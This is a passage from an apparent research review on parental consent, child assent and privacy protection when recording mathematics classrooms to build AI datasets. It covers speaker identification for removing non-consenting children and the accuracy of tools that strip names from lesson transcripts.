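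Not all of this will fit in readable type on the single page that van Woudenberg and colleagues recommend. The page can cover the decisions and the facts most likely to change a parent's mind, and a longer document can give the rest to those who want it. Company access and permanent release belong on the page, because a parent who discovered either later would have good reason to feel misled.

### Separate choices for separate uses

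A consent form with a single signature forces parents to accept or refuse everything together, though many would prefer to decide on each part separately. Van Woudenberg and colleagues asked parents to rate how open they were to sharing their child's anonymised research data, from 1 (least open) to 7. The average was 4.34 for sharing with other researchers but 3.16 for sharing in an open repository. A single signature would push some of these parents to refuse research they supported, and others to accept a public release they disliked.

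The university in the earlier example could ask five questions instead.

| Choice | Question to the parent | If the parent says no |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | May we record your child's voice in mathematics lessons? | The team keeps none of the child's speech. |
| Video | May we film your child? | The child can be in the sound recording but not the picture. |
| Research use | May our team study the recordings and train AI models on them? | Only the teacher may use them, to review the lesson. |
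| Restricted sharing | May approved outside researchers use them on our secure server? | Only the university's own team may use them. |
| Public release | May we publish what your child says, in writing and without names, for anyone to download? | Your child's words stay out of the public version. |

If companies could also apply to use the server, the form would need a sixth question, since a parent may trust a university but not a software firm. The order of the questions also matters, because each of the last three covers a wider audience than the one before, so a parent can stop agreeing wherever feels right.

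Some projects already let students opt out of parts of the recording. In *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026), students chose whether to wear particular sensors and whether to appear in audio and video recordings. These choices limit what researchers collect, but students also need to know who will see the recordings. The released videos show unblurred faces because the researchers wanted to preserve expressions and gaze.

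In *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written mathematics problems with the classes of eight American teachers and varied the consent method by type of data. They used opt-out consent for pupils' ratings and problem-solving steps, but required a parent's explicit consent for demographic details and written comments, which reveal more about a child.

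Giving parents separate choices makes more work for the researchers. Five yes-or-no questions give up to 32 combinations of answers, although many make no sense. A class discussion also mixes the voices of children whose parents chose differently. A team with few staff may do better to ask three questions instead of six, so that it can follow every parent's answers.

Long projects also have to decide how often to ask for consent. Van Woudenberg and colleagues described a scheme in which parents agree to a set of studies at the start of the school year, then are told about each one and can opt out. Parents rated the scheme 5.45 out of 7 overall, but were more hesitant about focus groups and automatic measurement. EDSI follows its classes over time, so a yearly consent form with notice of each new use would suit it.

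### Opt-in and opt-out consent

Walkington and colleagues' study is unusually helpful here because they used both methods with the same pupils. Parents of nine pupils opted out and parents of 364 did not. Parents of 207 opted in. If those 207 are among the 364, as seems likely, then 157 families (42%) gave no answer of any kind. When silence counts as a yes, 98% of the pupils are in the study, and when it counts as a no, 55% are. (A later passage refers to 237 pupils with parental consent, which would make it 64%.)

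Other studies have found similar gaps. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment outside schools, described in the systematic review *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*. Researchers who wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records randomly assigned 564 mothers to an opt-in procedure and 565 to an opt-out procedure. Only 21% of the mothers who had to opt in did so, whereas 95.6% of those who could opt out stayed in. Because the assignment was random, the gap must come from the procedure itself.

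Most school studies have weaker designs because they compare different projects or one school at different times. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies with response rates of 30% to 60% under opt-in consent and 90% to 100% under opt-out. A more recent meta-analysis of 38 studies of mental health screening in schools found 55% to 58% under opt-in and 90% to 96% under opt-out. Some projects do much worse, such as the English physical activity project in *The Feasibility of a Novel School Peer-Led Mentoring Model*, where only 26% of opt-in forms came back and the researchers switched to opt-out consent.

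Koning and van der Rijst also followed a Dutch study of teenage drinking in which parents could opt their children out in 2019. A year later, one school instead required parents to give consent, which they could do through its online system. Of the 691 pupils aged 12 to 17 who had taken part and were still due to be at school, 352 (50.9%) took part again.

The result is a little hard to interpret because Koning and van der Rijst counted every pupil who did not return a consent form as having no consent, and pupils aged 16 or over could decide for themselves. Some of the half without consent may therefore have been older pupils who refused even though their parents would have agreed.

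Losing children from a study matters more when those who remain differ from the rest, and they often do. Earlier studies found that opt-in samples had too few boys, older pupils and children from ethnic minorities, and in some cases too few pupils with low grades. *Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification* cites a mental health screening programme in which participation fell from 85% to 66% after a change to opt-in consent, with the steepest falls among the pupils at greatest risk. In the Dutch study, by contrast, the missing pupils were more often girls, and they were older, drank more and reported less strict rules about alcohol at home.

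So researchers cannot predict from other studies which children will be missing from their own. Most of this evidence also comes from surveys about drinking, smoking or mental health, topics that might lead a parent to refuse. A mathematics lesson is less sensitive, but practical obstacles, such as a lost form or a letter in a language the parent can't read, would be much the same. If these obstacles mainly exclude children from minority families, the recordings will contain too little of those children's speech, and a speech recogniser trained on them may transcribe those children less accurately.

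Liu and colleagues advise collecting demographic data on children who do not take part, to check for this bias. This is hard to reconcile with a family's refusal. A school could instead give the researchers totals for each class, such as the number of pupils who speak another language at home, as long as the groups are large enough that no child can be identified.

Supporters of opt-out consent argue that silence usually means agreement. Van Woudenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study that found parents who did not return an opt-in form were about ten times more likely to be willing than unwilling. Koning and van der Rijst estimate from the usual response rates that about 5% of parents really do not want their child in a given study.

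Both figures come from research that asked much less of families than a classroom recording does. A parent who doesn't mind a questionnaire may object strongly to a company keeping recordings of their child's voice. The 5% estimate also counts parents who never saw the letter or could not read it as willing, although no one knows what they would have said. Under opt-out consent, researchers cannot distinguish these parents from those who read the letter and were happy to take part.

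In a survey by van Woudenberg and colleagues, Dutch parents' ratings of opt-out consent depended on the kind of study. They rated it slightly higher than opt-in consent for studies in which a researcher observes a class (5.06 against 4.74 out of 7). Their rating fell to 3.57 when children would make photos or videos, and to 3.60 for questionnaires that collect identifiable information. The survey was small, covered one country and drew on people who had signed up to answer surveys, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere.

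Van Woudenberg and colleagues conclude that primary schools should use opt-in consent by default, except for group studies that record no identifiable information. They accept opt-out consent more readily in secondary schools. *The prevalence of eating behaviors among Canadian youth using cross-sectional school-based surveys* used opt-in consent for children under 14 and opt-out consent from age 14. Under the Canadian rule, nearly all the pupils in EDSI's grades would need opt-in consent. Van Woudenberg and colleagues' default would cover only the younger ones, since Dutch children start secondary school at about 12. But faces and voices are identifiable at any age, and the parents in the survey were wary of opt-out consent for identifiable information.

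Opt-in consent therefore seems right for a dataset that companies may use, despite the losses, and the sensible way to reduce those losses is to get more parents to answer. Koning and van der Rijst mention a promising procedure that required parents to reply whether or not they consented, and had a response rate of 85%. A school that already asks parents to complete an online form each September could add the question there, with no answer selected in advance.

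### Assent, and what counts as a child's no

Researchers need a parent's consent before they ask the child, and the child must also agree. Their explanation has to suit the child's age. A five-year-old can understand "We are filming your class today, and you can tell me if you don't want to be in it." A ten-year-old also needs to know that people outside the school, possibly including company employees, may listen to the recording. By 13, pupils can have their own version of the form with the same separate choices, since a pupil may be happy to have their voice recorded but hate being filmed.

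Research on medical decisions suggests that children can handle more than consent procedures usually assume. Van Woudenberg and colleagues cite evidence that children as young as nine can express reasonable preferences about their treatment, and that 12- to 14-year-olds are as competent as adults. But treatment is more immediate than a dataset. A nine-year-old may know whether she wants a camera in the room without understanding what it means for a stranger to train software on her voice. Many adults would struggle to understand that too, which is one reason to ask both the parent and the child.

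How researchers ask also matters, because children asked to raise their hands as a class will look at what their friends do. Some young children will say no when there is a simple way to do it. *Associations of Perceived School and Year Group Climate with Mental Health* surveyed Welsh primary pupils aged 7 to 11 under a three-stage opt-out procedure. The school agreed first, then parents had 14 days to refuse, and finally each child could decline on the day, skip questions or stop. In all, 32,606 children completed the survey, and another 628 (1.9%) opened it but declined.

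Withdrawing from a recording is harder than closing a survey, because a pupil who changes her mind halfway through a lesson would have to interrupt it in front of everyone while being recorded. The researchers could give each child a card to turn over if they want to stop, or agree on a word they can say to the teacher. They could also ask for consent again after the lesson, when a child knows what she said and may regret some of it.

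Very young children may not be able to give a meaningful answer. For *I code or AI code* (2026), researchers filmed classes of three- and four-year-olds in 62 Hong Kong kindergartens throughout a typical day. They report getting written consent from teachers, parents and the children themselves. Few three-year-olds can write their names or read a form, so the children's consent can have meant very little. The researchers did not film washroom breaks, which probably protected the children more than asking for their consent did.

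Researchers working with children this age have to watch for refusal as well as ask for consent. A child who hides his face, moves away whenever the camera comes near or goes quiet beside a microphone may be refusing, or he may be shy or tired. His teacher is more likely than a visitor to know which. The safe course is to turn the camera away and see whether he relaxes. That would have been difficult under the University of Washington plan for teachers to wear cameras, because a worn camera points wherever the teacher looks, and teachers usually turn towards an upset child.

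A nine-year-old whom EDSI recorded in 2025 will turn 18 in 2034, and may not remember the project or agree with what her mother signed. Asking her again at 18 would respect her more than relying on a form from fourth grade. But researchers would have to keep her name and a current address for nine years, while the experts Liu and colleagues interviewed want identifying details separated from the data as early as possible.

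To get around this, the researchers could give each family a code and a permanent address to write to. Former pupils could use these once they turned 18 to ask to be removed from the data that the university still controls. Few would do so, and some families would lose the code. Asking again would be too late for data already released to the public, so the view a child may later take is another reason to be cautious about the box on the form that allows public release.

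### Whether parents can refuse a school

Some critics think better consent forms cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that parents cannot freely consent to anything a school asks for because they cannot leave the school. European law has a related rule on consent where power is unequal, but the critics' argument does not depend on it.

Privacy International bases its case mainly on compulsory schooling and the difficulty of changing schools. It adds that families who keep their children out of school can face prosecution, and that other nearby schools may belong to the same authority and have the same policies. Home schooling takes money, time and skill that many parents do not have.

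The strongest version of this argument does not apply to a research project if a child who stays out of the dataset still gets the same lesson. Parents still face milder pressures. They may worry about what the teacher will think or fear that their child will feel left out, and families with insecure immigration status may be wary of refusing any official request.

Some methods that raise response rates add to that pressure. Van Woudenberg and colleagues recommend using the school's own channels, partly because parents may trust research more when it comes through the school. That trust can also lead parents to sign without reading. In the same survey, 42% of parents thought a gift for the class was a suitable reward. If the gift depends on how many families agree, a parent who refuses makes the other children less likely to receive it. Giving every class the gift regardless of the parents'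 answers avoids this.

Response rates offer some evidence that parents feel able to resist. Under opt-in consent, about half of parents commonly fail to return the form, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared the consequences. But ignoring a letter is easier than refusing a teacher in person. The University of Washington parents stopped a study, although Cox reported that the mother who spoke to 404 Media did so anonymously to avoid repercussions.

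Researchers can reduce the pressure on parents by collecting the answers themselves, allowing a couple of weeks for a decision, and making "no" as easy to tick as "yes". These steps don't make a school and a family equal, but few people sign anything completely free of pressure. It would be odd to forbid parents from agreeing to useful research because their consent might be imperfect. A ban would also take the decision away from parents who want to take part.

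The argument is more persuasive as a warning against relying too heavily on signed consent. Privacy International points out that under the GDPR, organisations must assess whether high-risk uses of data are necessary and proportionate before they start, and must collect no more than they need, whatever people have agreed to. An ethics board could apply a similar test to a classroom recording. It could assume that some parents will sign without reading the form, or because they feel uncomfortable refusing, and approve the project only if it would still treat their children acceptably.

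## Recording a class when some families have said no

Researchers seldom have consent for every child in a class, even when nearly all parents are willing. If each family in a class of 25 independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 25 agree is 0.95^25, or about 28%. At 99% per family, it is about 78%. Opt-in forms often get a yes from only about half of families, so the chance of full consent is often far lower than in these examples.

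Families in the same class don't decide independently. Chrzan and colleagues give consent rates for eight EDSI classes with 215 pupils in total. The average rates were 79.4% for audio and 70.3% for video, and the lowest were 50% and 39%. Three classes had audio consent for every pupil, and two of those also had full video consent. If each family had decided independently, with a 79.4% chance of agreeing to audio, a class of 28 would have had less than a 1% chance of full audio consent, but classes of 28 and 32 both had it. A shared teacher, a shared school or conversations between parents could explain the pattern. Chrzan and colleagues chose the eight classes partly because pupils' participation varied, so the averages may not hold for the whole project.

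### Keeping a child out of the recording

| Option | Cost to the child without consent | Cost to the teacher | Cost to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the class | Blame, if classmates learn whose family said no | No recording, and no feedback based on it | Loses every consenting child in the class |
| Move the child to another room | Misses the usual lesson, and everyone sees who leaves | Someone has to teach a second group | Shows a smaller class than the real one |
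| Seat the child out of view | May have to sit away from friends | Has to plan seats around the camera | Leaves gaps in the video and keeps the voice |
| Pause the recording | Draws attention whenever they speak | Interruptions | Loses other people's words too |
| Record everyone and remove the child later | Is recorded anyway, and may stay in by mistake | Almost none | Loses some consenting children's speech by mistake |

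Some institutions allow only the first option. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB's *Special procedures* prohibits video recording in a school class unless every pupil and instructor has signed a consent form, because leaving individuals out of the picture is "nearly impossible". The German lesson-video archive Fallarchiv HILDE applies the same rule to everyone who can be seen or heard, and its *Leitfaden Unterrichtsvideographie* (2024) also asks researchers to hang a sign on the classroom door so that nobody walks in without having consented. The University of Washington team had set a similar condition, according to its spokesperson.

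This rule best protects children whose families have not consented, but it can exclude many others. Of the eight EDSI classes, it would have left two, with 47 pupils, for video, and excluded 103 pupils whose parents had agreed to filming. It also gives every family a veto, which can lead to pressure to sign. A child could have a hard time if classmates know that the child's missing form is holding up the project.

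Moving the child to another room keeps both face and voice out of the recording. When Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) filmed lessons at a secondary school over a month and a half for *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, pupils who refused went to a parallel session with the same content. This is fair if the parallel session is as good as the recorded one, but it needs another teacher and a free room each time. In one of EDSI's classes, 16 of 35 pupils lacked audio consent, so the researchers would have had to split the class almost in half.

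The ethics board at Northwestern Health Sciences University in Minnesota objects to separating participants from the rest at all, because doing so shows everyone who declined and so may be coercive and stigmatising (*Image recording*, 2013). The objection is strongest when one or two children have to leave the room. It applies less to a change of seats, especially if the teacher moves several pupils at once and gives no reason.

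Changing seats is a common way to keep pupils without consent out of view. *Test Video Instructions*, from a University of Arizona research project, asks teachers to adjust the camera so that these pupils are not filmed, and suggests moving it closer to the board if only a few pupils have consented. This is fairly easy with one fixed camera, but Schneider, Lösch and Meyermann (2025) point out in *Unterrichtsvideos teilen* ("Sharing classroom videos") that it becomes harder as researchers film from more angles.

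Microphones still pick up a child who sits behind the camera. Sümer, Gerjets and colleagues (2020) note in *Automated Anonymisation of Visual and Audio Data in Classroom Studies* that pupils seated there may raise their hands and speak like anyone else, and they consider reseating an unnatural interference in how a class is organised.

Missing faces also make the remaining data harder to use. Chrzan and colleagues report that their two annotators had more trouble working out who was speaking when some pupils were not visible. But the annotators' agreement wasn't consistently lower in classes with less video consent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.95 for the class with the least video consent and 0.79 for a class where every pupil had it. A high score doesn't necessarily mean they identified the speakers, because they could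 also agree that a speaker was unknown.

During group work, researchers can choose which tables to record. Fallarchiv HILDE recommends pointing the camera at a single group and putting audio recorders on the tables. A single child without consent can make a mixed group's recording unusable. In Edgewood's *Guidelines for Instructors Using Students for Research*, which cover instructors who study their own students, an ethics board allows the use of such a recording only if the researcher can effectively exclude the person who refused. The board expects this to be impossible in many cases. A team could instead ask the teacher to make up some groups entirely of pupils with consent, then keep the sound only from those tables. The microphones would still pick up loud neighbours, and the teacher would have less freedom to decide who works together.

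Pausing the recording works for events the teacher can predict, such as a child presenting at the board, but not for ordinary discussion. Of the 1,030 pupil utterances that Chrzan and colleagues analysed, 510 lasted a second or less, so many would be over before anyone could press a button. A pause long enough to be safe would also cut out the teacher's reply, which is often what the researchers want to study.

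### Recording everyone and removing some children afterwards

EDSI uses the last option for sound. Its microphones record the whole class, so the teacher can run the lesson normally and nobody has to move. Chrzan and colleagues say they built their speaker identification system for two reasons: to find and anonymise the speech of pupils without consent, and to follow individual pupils through a lesson.

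NWHSU's board objects that researchers who blur or erase a student from a video later have still recorded that student against their will. How much this matters depends partly on why the parent refused. A mother may not mind a recording that one researcher deletes the same evening if she only wants to keep her son's voice from companies, but she will mind if she doesn't want him recorded at all.

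The law may determine whether a class can be recorded when some families have said no. The University of Oregon's ethics staff remind researchers in *Audio Recording, Video Recording, and/or Photography* that recording someone without express permission is illegal in Oregon. They also expect anyone who records a class to explain how they will exclude people who do not consent, or otherwise respect their wishes. A promise to delete the recording later would not satisfy the Texas rule on written parental consent.

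In 2020, Sümer and colleagues suggested asking all families for permission to record, including those who did not want to take part in the study, and promising to anonymise their children. Researchers would keep the original recording for a few hours, or a day at most. A consent form could include this as a separate question: "If you do not want your child in the study, may we record the class and delete your child's part within a day?" Some parents would say yes, but researchers would still need one of the other options for children whose parents said no to both questions.

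The 2020 proposal uses software to find the child who is not taking part. The software draws a box around every face in each frame and links the boxes that overlap from one frame to the next, which works because pupils mostly stay in their seats. A person selects a good sequence of images of the child, and the software compares every other face with these and blurs or blacks out the ones that match. Diarization groups the speech in the recording by voice, and a person identifies the child's speech and silences it. Sümer and colleagues preferred silence to a disguised voice because they thought researchers should not store the behaviour of someone who had refused, and because the child's words might be private.

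Sümer and colleagues tested the face matching on 14 people in 18 lessons from YouTube, about six and a half hours of video. It scored 0.95 on a measure of how reliably it ranks images of the right person above images of other people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a good score, but it does not measure how many frames would remain unblurred, and one clear frame can be enough to recognise a child. They gave much less evidence on sound, showing the result for one ten-minute example with no error rate. They found that in recordings longer than 15 to 20 minutes, the software sometimes split one speaker into several, particularly whoever talked most. They concluded that a person would still have to check and correct the output.

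Newer software would probably do better on both tasks. But to remove a child's face with this method, researchers would still have to make a biometric template of it first. In Europe, they would probably need explicit consent for that from parents who had already refused to let their child take part.

*I code or AI code*, a more recent study for which researchers filmed Hong Kong kindergartens, gives less detail. It reports that they removed people "filmed incidentally without consent" in post-production, but not how they did it, how many people they removed or how many they missed. A language model scored transcripts of the lessons, so someone would have had to find a child's words as well as remove the child from the picture.

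### How EDSI works out who is speaking

To delete one child's speech, researchers first have to know which speech is that child's. EDSI's system tries to name the speaker of each utterance in a transcript, as follows:

1. Software takes the reading samples that the teacher and the pupils with consent recorded at the start of the year and cuts them into three-second pieces. It turns each piece into a speaker embedding of 192 numbers, so each person has about ten to twenty reference embeddings.
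2. The software makes an embedding from each utterance in the lesson and measures how far it is from every candidate's references. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, this cosine distance is 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and larger when the voices are less alike.
3. The software also uses the transcription company's speaker labels. It compares each candidate with the average embedding of all the turns under one label, and with the longest of those turns. A one-second "yeah" can then benefit from a longer sentence by the same child.
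4. A language model, GPT-5-mini, reads the transcript with a list of names and identifies the speakers it is confident about, from clues such as the teacher calling on a pupil by name.
5. A classifier combines all these clues with the length of the utterance. It consists of 800 small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it. For each candidate, the classifier estimates the probability that this person spoke, and the highest probability wins.

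Chrzan and colleagues trained the classifier on seven lessons, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until each lesson had been the test. The system named the right pupil for 39.0% of pupil utterances when it used sound alone and chose the nearest voice, and for 50.3% when it also used the other clues. A random guess among the pupils with consent would be right about 5% of the time. The full system told teacher and pupils apart 99.3% of the time, compared with 88.0% for sound alone.

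The paper also describes pupil identification as rising from 39% to 71%. The 71% matches its top-three figure, which counts an answer as correct if the right pupil is among the system's three best guesses. The fair comparison is between 39.0% and 50.3%.

The length of the utterance makes a large difference:

| Length of utterance | Pupil utterances | Right pupil named | Right pupil in top three |
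|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 510 | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 351 | 55.0% | 76.1% |
| 3 to 5 seconds | 90 | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 55 | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| Over 10 seconds | 24 | 79.2% | 95.8% |
| All | 1,030 | 50.3% | 71.4% |

A parent's refusal covers their child's short utterances as well as the long ones. Chrzan and colleagues emphasise the long utterances, where pupils explain their reasoning, which makes sense for research on learning. But more than four fifths of the pupil utterances lasted three seconds or less.

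Part of the difficulty is that the embedding software learned almost entirely from adult voices. Chrzan and colleagues also tried versions trained further on children's speech, but these did no better and sometimes worse.

### Finding children who gave no voice sample

Only people with consent gave voice samples. The system therefore has no sample to compare with the voice of a child whose parents refused, and collecting one would mean making a voiceprint of that child. The researchers have to identify these children's speech by elimination. If an utterance does not sound enough like the teacher or any pupil with consent, it may belong to a pupil without consent.

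The published accuracy figures do not measure this. Chrzan and colleagues tested the system on 2,801 of the 3,999 utterances, the ones their annotators could attribute to the teacher or to a pupil with consent. The rest included several people talking at once, inaudible speech, and children's voices that the annotators could not match to a pupil with consent. Children without consent would be in that last group. In the test, the correct speaker was always one of the candidates, so the system never had to recognise that the speaker was someone else.

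In practice, the researchers would need a cut-off for deciding which utterances to keep. They could set one because Chrzan and colleagues adjusted the system's probabilities to match how often it was right. For example, the researchers could keep an utterance only if the system gave a probability of at least 90% that a particular person covered by consent had said it.

With a low cut-off, the system will attribute some speech by children without consent to their classmates. Those words stay in the dataset against the family's wishes and appear in another child's record, next to that child's test scores. A girl with consent may then seem to have made a mistake in fractions that the boy beside her made. With a high cut-off, the researchers will delete some speech that they were allowed to keep. They would lose short answers most often, and with them much of what quiet pupils say, which could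 bias the data.

Researchers should accept losing a good deal of usable data to avoid keeping speech from children whose families haven't consented, because that loss is less serious than breaking a promise to a family. Even a good filter will miss some of this speech. If these children speak 40 times in a lesson and the filter catches 90% of those utterances, four remain in the data, and the researchers don't know which ones.

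The annotators agreed on about 91% of their labels. In most of the remaining disagreements, one annotator had written "child" and the other had named a particular pupil. Chrzan and colleagues kept the name, which gave them more examples for training. If the purpose is to protect children whose families have not consented, it would be safer to delete an utterance when one careful listener can't tell who is speaking.

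Better evidence on removing a speaker comes from psychiatry. In *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings*, Colonel, Katzman and colleagues (2026) used standard software to delete the clinician from 48 conversations with patients and, separately, to delete the patient. The conversations averaged about 42 minutes, and people checked what remained after each deletion. The software removed all of the clinician's speech from only nine recordings and all of the patient's from only five. The typical (median) recording still had 7.5 seconds of the clinician's speech or 23 seconds of the patient's.

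The speakers were adults, with only two voices to tell apart. A classroom has many similar young voices and a lot more noise, so the same software would probably miss more there. The count was also lenient, because the checkers ignored brief responses such as "mmhmm" and every missed passage they marked lasted at least a second. About half of the EDSI pupils' utterances lasted a second or less.

Colonel and colleagues then tested whether AI models could find the missed speech. The best-balanced combination pooled the results of 14 set-ups and found 87% of the missed passages, but about two thirds of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Colonel and colleagues suggest running such a check first and having people listen to whatever it flags. This would take much less time than listening to everything, but any missed passages the models also overlooked would stay in the data.

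If a team cannot do that much listening, it could delete all the pupils' speech and keep only the teacher's. EDSI's system is much better at telling the teacher from the pupils, but an error rate of 0.7% over 2,801 utterances means about 20 errors, or two or three per lesson, nearly all in very short utterances. Some of these would be pupils mistaken for the teacher. The remaining speech would be enough to study how teachers ask questions, but useless for training software to recognise children's speech.

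Deleting a child's voice does not delete what other people say about them. Teachers often repeat an answer before building on it, so "Jason thinks it's three quarters" can remain after researchers have removed everything Jason said. Someone also has to read the transcript to find these mentions. It is safest to remove both the child's speech and the mentions before the recording leaves the research team, but this is not possible with EDSI's system because it works from the transcription company's transcript.

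## Removing names and other identifying details from transcripts

Lesson transcripts are full of names and other identifying details. Even when every family in a class has consented, researchers have to find these details and remove or replace them before sharing the text, ideally without changing the mathematical content.

An invented exchange from a sixth-grade lesson shows the usual difficulties. The teacher reads out a problem: "Lena has 12 stickers and gives away 3. What fraction is that, Pascal?" Pascal answers "3/12", and a girl at the next table says of her brother, "3/12 is Theo's birthday!" "Wish him a happy birthday, Maya," says the teacher, "and now look at the fourth row of Pascal's triangle." At the end of the lesson Maya explains why she has no homework to hand in: "My dad fell off the fire station roof and we were at the hospital all Sunday."

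### Deciding what to remove

The team first needs a written list of what counts as personally identifiable information. In *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) published 4,654 transcripts from a nonprofit that tutors low-income American pupils in mathematics online. Their list has 15 types: names, ages, dates, schools, addresses, local landmarks, and nine kinds of contact detail or identifying number. They drew on COPPA, FERPA and the 18 identifiers in the US health privacy rules. Names of public figures and fictional characters stay in the transcripts.

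By this list, the transcript of Maya's class contains four identifiers: the names of Maya, Theo and the pupil Pascal, and Theo's birthday. Lena, Pascal's triangle and the first "3/12" don't count, because Lena is only a character in the problem, Pascal's triangle is a mathematical term and the first "3/12" is an answer. The list does not cover the accident at the fire station.

Teams differ in which details they remove. The tutoring company that supplied the transcripts for *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) redacted 12 types of personally identifiable information, but not ages or dates, so a child's birthday would have stayed in the transcript.

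Researchers can keep some real names out of transcripts by avoiding them during recording. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (Ocumpaugh, Paquette and colleagues, 2025), a manual for interviewing pupils during lessons, recommends avoiding legal names, and the children in its examples go by animal names. Even so, one pupil, known as Eagle, gives the interviewer a real name. A teacher would struggle to use pseudonyms for 25 pupils throughout an hour's lesson, so recordings of ordinary lessons will contain many more real names.

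### Precision, recall and F1

Software can find email addresses and phone numbers by their fixed patterns. Names are harder to find, so most tools use a language model that takes the surrounding words into account. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines both methods.

A tool that flags identifying details in transcripts can miss a real identifier or flag something harmless. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a tool flags "Pascal" twice, "3/12" twice, "Lena" once and "Maya" once, and three of these six flags are correct. Its precision is 0.5. If the only identifier it misses is "Theo", it has found three of four, so its recall is 0.75.

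The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.6. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool with very low precision or recall gets a low F1 even if the other is high.

F1 gives equal weight to missed names and false alarms, but a missed name exposes a child, while a false alarm deprives a researcher of a fraction or the name of a theorem. Anyone choosing a tool should therefore look at recall first, then check that precision is high enough to leave a usable text. Because a score covers only what is on the list, a tool could have a perfect F1 and still leave in the whole story about Maya's father.

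### Fractions that look like dates

Zhou and colleagues built MathEd-PII, a set of 1,000 online tutoring sessions for testing these tools. The company that supplied the transcripts had already redacted them with a customised version of Presidio and would not release the originals. The researchers therefore had a language model judge from context whether each redaction had removed real PII, look for anything Presidio had missed, and invent replacements. Three researchers checked the model's output for 100 sessions and revised its instructions until the new version fixed at least 95% of the errors they had marked.

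Presidio redacted text in 4,648 messages, and in 65% of them it removed something harmless. Over 99% of the strings it labelled as driver's licence numbers were something else, apparently including the decimals of 1335.8571 in one message. More than half of the false positives came from passages dense with mathematics, which made up only about a third of the text. Presidio also missed 159 names. Capital letters seem to matter, because in simulated examples it found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

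Zhou and colleagues then ran standard Presidio and six commercial language models on the repaired transcripts. The better Presidio version had a recall of 0.747, a precision of 0.254 and an F1 of 0.379. It wrongly labelled 3,386 items as dates in a collection with only a handful of real ones, so it might well flag both of the "3/12"s in Maya's class. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F1, 0.821, when the prompt also included whether each message belonged to a mathematical passage. With that prompt, it wrongly labelled 16 items as dates.

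Gemini scored 0.818 with a plain prompt, so nearly all of the improvement over Presidio came from using a large language model rather than from telling it about the mathematics, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. Recall barely improved, and at 0.764 Gemini still missed almost a quarter of the identifiers. That figure covers only identifiers that the first language model or the company's software had found.

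Fractions may be mistaken for dates less often in transcripts of spoken lessons than in typed chat. A pupil says "three twelfths" aloud, and if the transcriber writes this in words rather than as 3/12, it doesn't look like a date. Research teams could ask for fractions to be written in words when they order transcripts.

### Deciding in context what to keep

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, split the work into two stages that both run on the researchers' own computer:

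1. Two small language models, trained on transcripts in which people had marked the PII, search each turn for possible identifiers. The system takes anything that either model flags, which raises recall and lowers precision. Simple rules catch email addresses, phone numbers and the like, and the system redacts these straight away.
2. A larger model, Google's openly available Gemma with 31 billion parameters, receives each remaining candidate with the dialogue around it and the role of the speaker. It answers "redact" or "keep", with instructions to redact when in doubt.

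In Maya's class, the first stage should flag both uses of "Pascal". The second stage should redact the name in "What fraction is that, Pascal?", where the teacher is addressing a person, and keep it where it comes before "triangle".

The test used 100 short sessions from one online tutoring company and 100 longer ones from another. Three people had marked the personally identifiable information in all of them, and most of it was names. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores on the two companies' sessions.

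| System | Recall, short sessions | Recall, long sessions | Precision, short sessions | Precision, long sessions | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, Gemma as reviewer | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.958 |
| Gemma alone, trained on the same transcripts | 0.891 | 0.474 | 0.913 | 0.952 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no training | 0.770 | 0.389 | 0.962 | 0.984 | 0.706 |
| Presidio, default settings | 0.824 | 0.906 | 0.153 | 0.299 | 0.354 |

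The comparison with Gemini, a commercial model, is uneven because the two-stage system had learned from 1,105 marked transcripts, while Gemini had no examples and had to search a whole session at once. Gemma alone is a fairer comparison because it had the same training, and it scored only 0.767. Reviewing candidates one at a time seems to work much better than searching a long dialogue in a single pass. With a smaller version of Gemma, recall in a single pass fell from 0.54 on the shortest dialogues to 0.11 on the longest. An hour of class discussion would also be long, so pasting a whole lesson into a chatbot and asking for the names is probably a poor method.

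Zhang and colleagues also assembled 130 dialogues containing both real pupils' names and names from the mathematics, such as characters in word problems. The two-stage system's macro F1 fell only slightly, to 0.932, but with smaller reviewers it fell to 0.753 or 0.682. Gemini scored 0.873, much higher than in the first test. It found 94% of the names in the long dialogues, so length cannot fully explain its earlier poor recall.

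On the short dialogues, Gemini had an advantage for protecting children because it found every real name, while the two-stage system missed about one in nine. However, over a third of the names Gemini flagged were false alarms.

Telling the reviewer to keep names in word problems raised F1 on the short ambiguous dialogues from 0.680 to 0.894. In the examples for those instructions, Zhang and colleagues avoided names that the system had got wrong in the test. This suggests that they had seen the errors when they wrote the final version, so the score could well be lower on new transcripts.

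The instruction is also risky in classrooms because teachers like to use their own pupils' names in problems. If the teacher had said "Maya has 12 stickers" about a real pupil, the reviewer would have had good reason to keep her name.

### When the detector belongs to another company

A team that sends a transcript to a commercial model for de-identification is sharing names and other identifying details with an outside company before they have been removed. A consent form that mentions only university researchers does not cover this sharing.

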